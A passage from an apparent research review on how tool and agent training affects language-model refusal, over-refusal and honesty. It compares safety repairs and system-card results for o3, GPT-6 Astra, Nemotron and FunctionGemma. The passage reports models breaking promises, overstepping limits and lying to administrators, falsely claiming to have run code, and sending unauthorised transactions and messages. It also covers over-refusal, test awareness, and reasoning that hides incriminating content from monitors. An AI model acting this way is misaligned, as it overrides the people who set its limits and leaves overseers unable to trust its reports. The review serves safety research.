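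The comparison on code may understate how well the safety prompt worked, because the prompt told the agent to replace risky commands with safer ones where possible. An agent that did so would have behaved well without refusing, so ASR would be a better basis for comparing the two methods on code.

Safety prompts also had large effects in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests and on the Qwen2.5-7B agent trained on *AgentAlign*, although that agent then refused more of the harmless tasks too. Neither experiment tested Lyu and colleagues' central idea that the prompt works better if it was absent from training. Testing this would require a second agent fine-tuned with the safety prompt in place.

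Sun and colleagues' results suggest another change at this stage, which is to let an agent complete some ordinary tasks before it receives user requests. They measured the effect on chat models without further fine-tuning, so it might be weaker in models fine-tuned to call tools.

### Access and combinations

The repairs also differ in how much control over the model they require.

| Repair | What the developer needs | Tested on agent training data | Over-refusal |
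|---|---|---|---|
| FRPO | Control of the original safety training | No | Indirectly, through a helpfulness score |
| RefusalGuard | Weights and activations, in training and in use | No | Not measured |
| Weight averaging | Control of each training step | No | No figures in Promptfoo's entry |
| SafeLoRA | The LoRA changes, the chat model and its version before chat training | No | Measured, with a large rise for Llama |
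| PING | Control of the reply's opening or the user's message, plus some test tasks | Yes, web and code | Indirectly, through success on harmless tasks |
| Safety prompt at use | Control of the system prompt | Yes, web and code | Indirectly, through success on harmless tasks |

A company that fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's service can usually apply only the last two repairs, and these protect the model only while the company controls the prompt. Anyone who obtains the weights of an open agent can run it without the added sentence, whereas FRPO and SafeLoRA change the weights themselves.

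Because the repairs act at different times, developers can combine them. Sabbaghi and colleagues had their FRPO model write new replies to 5% of its safety prompts and mixed these into the maths fine-tuning data, which preserved still more of the model's safety. Hahm and colleagues found that adding the guard model WildGuard to PING raised refusal of risky code by another 5.3 points on average without reducing success on the chores. For Qwen2.5, the refusal rate was 29.9% with PING alone, 32.6% with WildGuard alone and 38.9% with both.

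## Evidence from released models

Companies test their models for refusal and honesty before release, and outside groups often run their own tests. These results cover far more capable models than most of the training experiments do, but they can't isolate the effect of tool training. Between releases, a company may change the pretraining data, the rewards, the safety training and the software around the model, and it doesn't normally publish a version trained the same way but without tool training.

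### o3 and o4-mini

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that it had trained by reinforcement learning to use tools such as web search and Python. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) compares them with o1, an earlier reasoning model, on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions on many subjects, and PersonQA, a set of factual questions about people.

The first two columns of results below are OpenAI's. The other two follow from them, assuming both published rates are shares of all questions. The guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right.

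| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 83% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 100% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 99% |

On PersonQA, o3 left far fewer questions unanswered than o1. Its share of right answers was 12 percentage points higher, and its share of wrong answers was 17 points higher. OpenAI observes that o3 makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, and says more research is needed to understand the cause. It adds that smaller models such as o4-mini know less and tend to invent more.

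Training that rewards correct answers and gives no credit for abstaining would produce this pattern, with or without tools. But o3 and o1 differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to test that explanation.

Refusal barely changed from o1 to o3 and o4-mini. On OpenAI's harder set of harmful requests, o1 and o3 both gave acceptable answers 92% of the time, and o4-mini 90%. On harmless requests that touch on safety topics, o1 complied 86% of the time and o3 84%. These tests score what a model writes, so they could miss a drop in refusal that appears only in tool calls.

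Transluce, a research organisation, found a different kind of dishonesty in a pre-release version of o3. The model claimed to have run code that it had no means of running. This is tool hallucination in the broad sense, like the invented restaurant search in the experiments by Yin and colleagues. Perhaps o3 was trained with a Python tool so often that it kept describing such work when the tool was missing. To check this, researchers would need a version of o3 trained without that tool.

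Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave o3 and o4-mini goals and strongly urged the models to pursue them. In one test, o3 could get administrator rights only by promising not to use a certain tool. It promised, then used the tool when that helped with its task. In another, an agent had a limit of 100 computing credits and was told not to change it. The agent raised the limit to 500 and later told an administrator that it had stayed within the original amount. But both models scored lower than o1 on Apollo's tests of scheming overall, so honesty didn't get worse on every measure.

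### Broken tools and false reports in GPT-6

By September 2026, OpenAI was directly testing whether its models admit that a tool isn't working. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a task would normally need a web search but the search tool doesn't work. A model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge the problem with the tool. A second test, on coding tasks, counts misleading final reports, such as false claims about finished work, access to tools or checks on the code.

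The table shows how many times higher the older model's failure rate was, with each model at maximum reasoning effort. The last two columns come from slightly updated versions of the tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol vs GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna vs GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken search tool | 10 times | nearly 16 times | nearly 3 times |
| Misleading coding reports | 4 times | nearly 8 times | more than 3 times |

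These are large improvements, but a ratio doesn't show how common the fault still is. A tenfold drop could be from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they tend to provoke dishonesty, and it left out the instructions against deception that its products include, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. The search test is fairly lenient because, as described, it would pass a model that admits it couldn't search and then makes up an answer.

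The results show that a model with extensive tool skills can become better at admitting that a tool has failed. They can't isolate the effect of the tool training, because OpenAI also did alignment work on Astra, from the pretraining data to the grading of RL. That grading penalised cheating and unauthorised actions, whereas the earlier experiments with small models mostly used rewards with no such penalty.

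### Harmful requests and careless actions

OpenAI also gave Astra difficult harmful requests in agent settings and scored its actions as well as its final reply. It found Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognising harm and avoiding harmful actions. But Astra's safety scores were lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's on cybersecurity requests, at 0.992 compared with 0.998 in simulated agent environments and 0.970 compared with 0.983 in chats from real use.

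All six models in that comparison scored higher in the simulated agent environments than in chat, the reverse of what Gupta found. Gupta's prompts were matched, but the requests in this comparison differ between the two settings, and the chats may simply be harder.

Some of the added safety came with more over-refusal. SecureBio, an outside group, tested the models with their safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. OpenAI found fewer unnecessary refusals in its broader tests, so the increase in over-refusal may be specific to biology.

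In another set of tests, OpenAI gave the models ordinary office work, with vague instructions and confusing permissions that made mistakes likely. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask the user.

| Share of runs | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
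|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

OpenAI trained Astra to take care with consequential actions and to follow the policy. Kovalenko and Redchych's small office agent also learned to ask before acting, but it was less careful with unfamiliar shopping tools. Astra's results suggest that broader training of this kind can carry over better, though the two studies differ in almost everything else, including model size.

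The policy alone reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes by 10.8 points. With the policy, the two models differed by only 5 points. Comparing an older model without the policy to a newer one with it would therefore make an improvement that comes mostly from the prompt look like an improvement in the model.

### Other changes that affect the comparison

Both the tests and the software around the models change between reports. When OpenAI slightly updated its test of whether a model tries to get round a blocked command, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose from 5% to 7.3%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, mentions an update, released alongside the model, to the program that runs OpenAI's coding agent.

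The announcement also gives the best score a model reached at any level of reasoning effort, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests.

GPT-6 Sol misbehaved less than GPT-5.6 Sol in an OpenAI test, and the awareness of being tested that the models expressed in their reasoning doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI had GPT-6 Sol redo about 50,000 coding tasks from its own staff and found 42 cases of serious misbehaviour, against 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of about 36%. GPT-6 Sol's written reasoning showed signs that it had noticed the test in 4.76% of runs, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.83% for Astra. Leaving out every task on which any of the three models showed such signs gave a reduction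 of 37%. Unexpressed awareness may still have contributed, since models could notice a test without writing that they had.

Minor problems also fell, from 19.67% of tasks to 14.80%. Deception and concealed uncertainty were among the problems that declined most, while cases of data leaving the system increased. OpenAI's method relies on reading the model's reasoning, a check that is becoming less reliable. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its reasoning shows and less likely to write down anything incriminating. GPT-6 Sol is also better at this control than GPT-5.6 Sol, so detected deception could have dropped partly because the model's reasoning reveals less.

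### Factual errors and guessing

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra makes far fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took the test questions from conversations in which users had reported errors by earlier models, so a new model can do better on the test just by making its mistakes on different questions.

Fewer errors also don't show that a model abstains more readily. With the guessing rate defined as it was for o3, the share of all questions that a model gets wrong is

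$$\text{wrong answers} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{guessing rate}$$

For example, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly and has a guessing rate of 60% gives wrong answers to 12% of all questions. If its accuracy rises to 90% and its guessing rate stays the same, that share halves to 6%, although the model is no more likely to answer "I don't know".

### Nemotron's calls to missing tools

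NVIDIA's report on *Nemotron 3 Nano*, released in December 2025, comes closer to a controlled test because it compares one model before and after a single short round of training. When the prompt offered no tools, the model still called one in 8.33% of its answers on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and in 1.25% on AIME25, a maths competition.

The habit may have come from the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data, in which many worked solutions to science problems used Python. The report isn't enough to confirm this, because NVIDIA doesn't give the rate before SFT.

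To correct the fault, NVIDIA used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 2,000 maths and science problems, and these produced about 50,000 preference examples of three kinds:

- With no tools offered, the preferred answer was the correct one.
- With tools offered, the preferred answer was again the correct one.
- With no tools offered, any answer that tried to call a tool counted as the worse one.

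The training took only 50 steps of 128 examples, so it used at most 6,400 of them.

| Test, no tools offered | Calls to missing tools | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 8.33% → 0.7% | 65.15% → 69.19% |
| AIME25 | 1.25% → 0% | 80.88% → 84.58% |

The fault in NVIDIA's model was much easier to fix than the one in Yin and colleagues' tool-trained model, which DPO only partly repaired. NVIDIA's model could solve many of the problems by reasoning alone, so it only had to stop calling a tool and carry on. In Yin and colleagues' test, the model had to stop trying to answer and admit it couldn't help. NVIDIA's examples also rewarded correct answers, which probably explains some of the gain in accuracy.

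The released Nemotron doesn't include the DPO step, because NVIDIA found that RL worked about as well. NVIDIA counted only actual calls, which may explain why its result seems to conflict with the experiments in which RL increased tool hallucination. A reward for correct answers gives a model some reason to avoid calling a missing tool, since the call returns nothing useful. But it gives the model no reason to avoid making up an answer, which NVIDIA's measure wouldn't detect.

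### Safety data in an open agent model

NVIDIA also describes the safety data it used in the later stages of Nemotron's training. Few of the experiments on small models included such data. NVIDIA trained a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, partly on pairs of answers to harmful and harmless prompts. It labeled safe answers to harmful prompts as better than harmful ones, and helpful answers to harmless prompts as better than unnecessary refusals. It produced the refusals by adding refusal templates to the prompts. It used five open models to write the answers, to add variety.

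Nemotron then learned from the reward model's scores. The pairs penalise over-refusal as well as harm, so this stage should discourage both. But the pairs are ordinary prompts and answers, and NVIDIA doesn't describe any in which the model refuses to make a harmful tool call.

The order of training also matters. NVIDIA ran RL with automatically checked rewards both before and after this stage. The tasks included 690 office jobs, such as sending email and scheduling meetings, with 26 tools, and about 1,000 banking conversations. For both, a program ran the agent's tool calls and compared the resulting database with the correct one. An agent that refused a job would normally fail this check.

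The last stage of training therefore rewarded finishing harmless tasks, after the model had learned from the safety pairs. Kang and colleagues saw a small drop in harm avoidance in this situation. NVIDIA's main results table covers knowledge, reasoning, agent work, chat, long documents and other languages, but has no refusal test, so it can't show whether Nemotron still refused harmful requests after this stage.

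### FunctionGemma

FunctionGemma is a 270-million-parameter model that Google trained specifically for function calling. Unsloth, a company that redistributes open models, hosts a copy of the model card, which describes the model's uses and tests. In the card, Google advises against using FunctionGemma for direct conversation and recommends fine-tuning it for a particular job, such as converting the request "Turn on the flashlight" into a phone command.

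The safety tests in the card cover child safety, harmful content and harmful stereotypes. Google reports few violations and major improvements over earlier Gemma models, but it gives no figures and tested only in English. It also mentions tests that use images, although it describes FunctionGemma as suited to text-only function calling. Google may have adapted this part from another Gemma model's card.

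None of the tests Google describes checks whether the model would make a harmful function call. This hardly matters for a flashlight or a calendar, since the app controls which functions the model can use. It would matter more if a developer added a function that sends messages or money. The developer could learn little about that risk from a test of harmful text, because the model normally outputs function calls.

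Google reports that on BFCL, a function-calling test, FunctionGemma correctly made no call on 73.7% of questions for which no tool fitted, which means it made an unnecessary call on about 26% of them. When a tool did fit, it made a call 61.1% of the time. The 73.7% score looks less impressive beside this second figure, because a model that seldom calls tools will score well on questions that need no call.

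### Checks after a customer's fine-tune

Developers who fine-tune FunctionGemma for an app also need to check how the extra training changed the model. In Google's example, fine-tuning raised accuracy on a set of phone commands called Mobile Actions from 58% to 85%, a relative gain that Google DeepMind advertises as a 47% improvement. The model card doesn't repeat the BFCL or safety tests on the fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning could therefore have removed the model's ability to make no call, as it did with the small Tajik model.

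Google also offers the Tuning Lab, which lets developers fine-tune FunctionGemma without writing code. According to Google's *A Guide to Fine-Tuning FunctionGemma*, developers upload a table with three columns: the user's prompt, the tool's name and the tool's arguments. The table has no column for a written reply, so developers can't easily include examples in which the model refuses or says that no tool fits.

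The Tuning Lab automatically tests performance before and after training and shows the improvement. Google doesn't describe a refusal test in this check. Before and after training, developers could also run a fixed set of harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and requests that no tool can serve. This would measure changes that an accuracy score leaves out.
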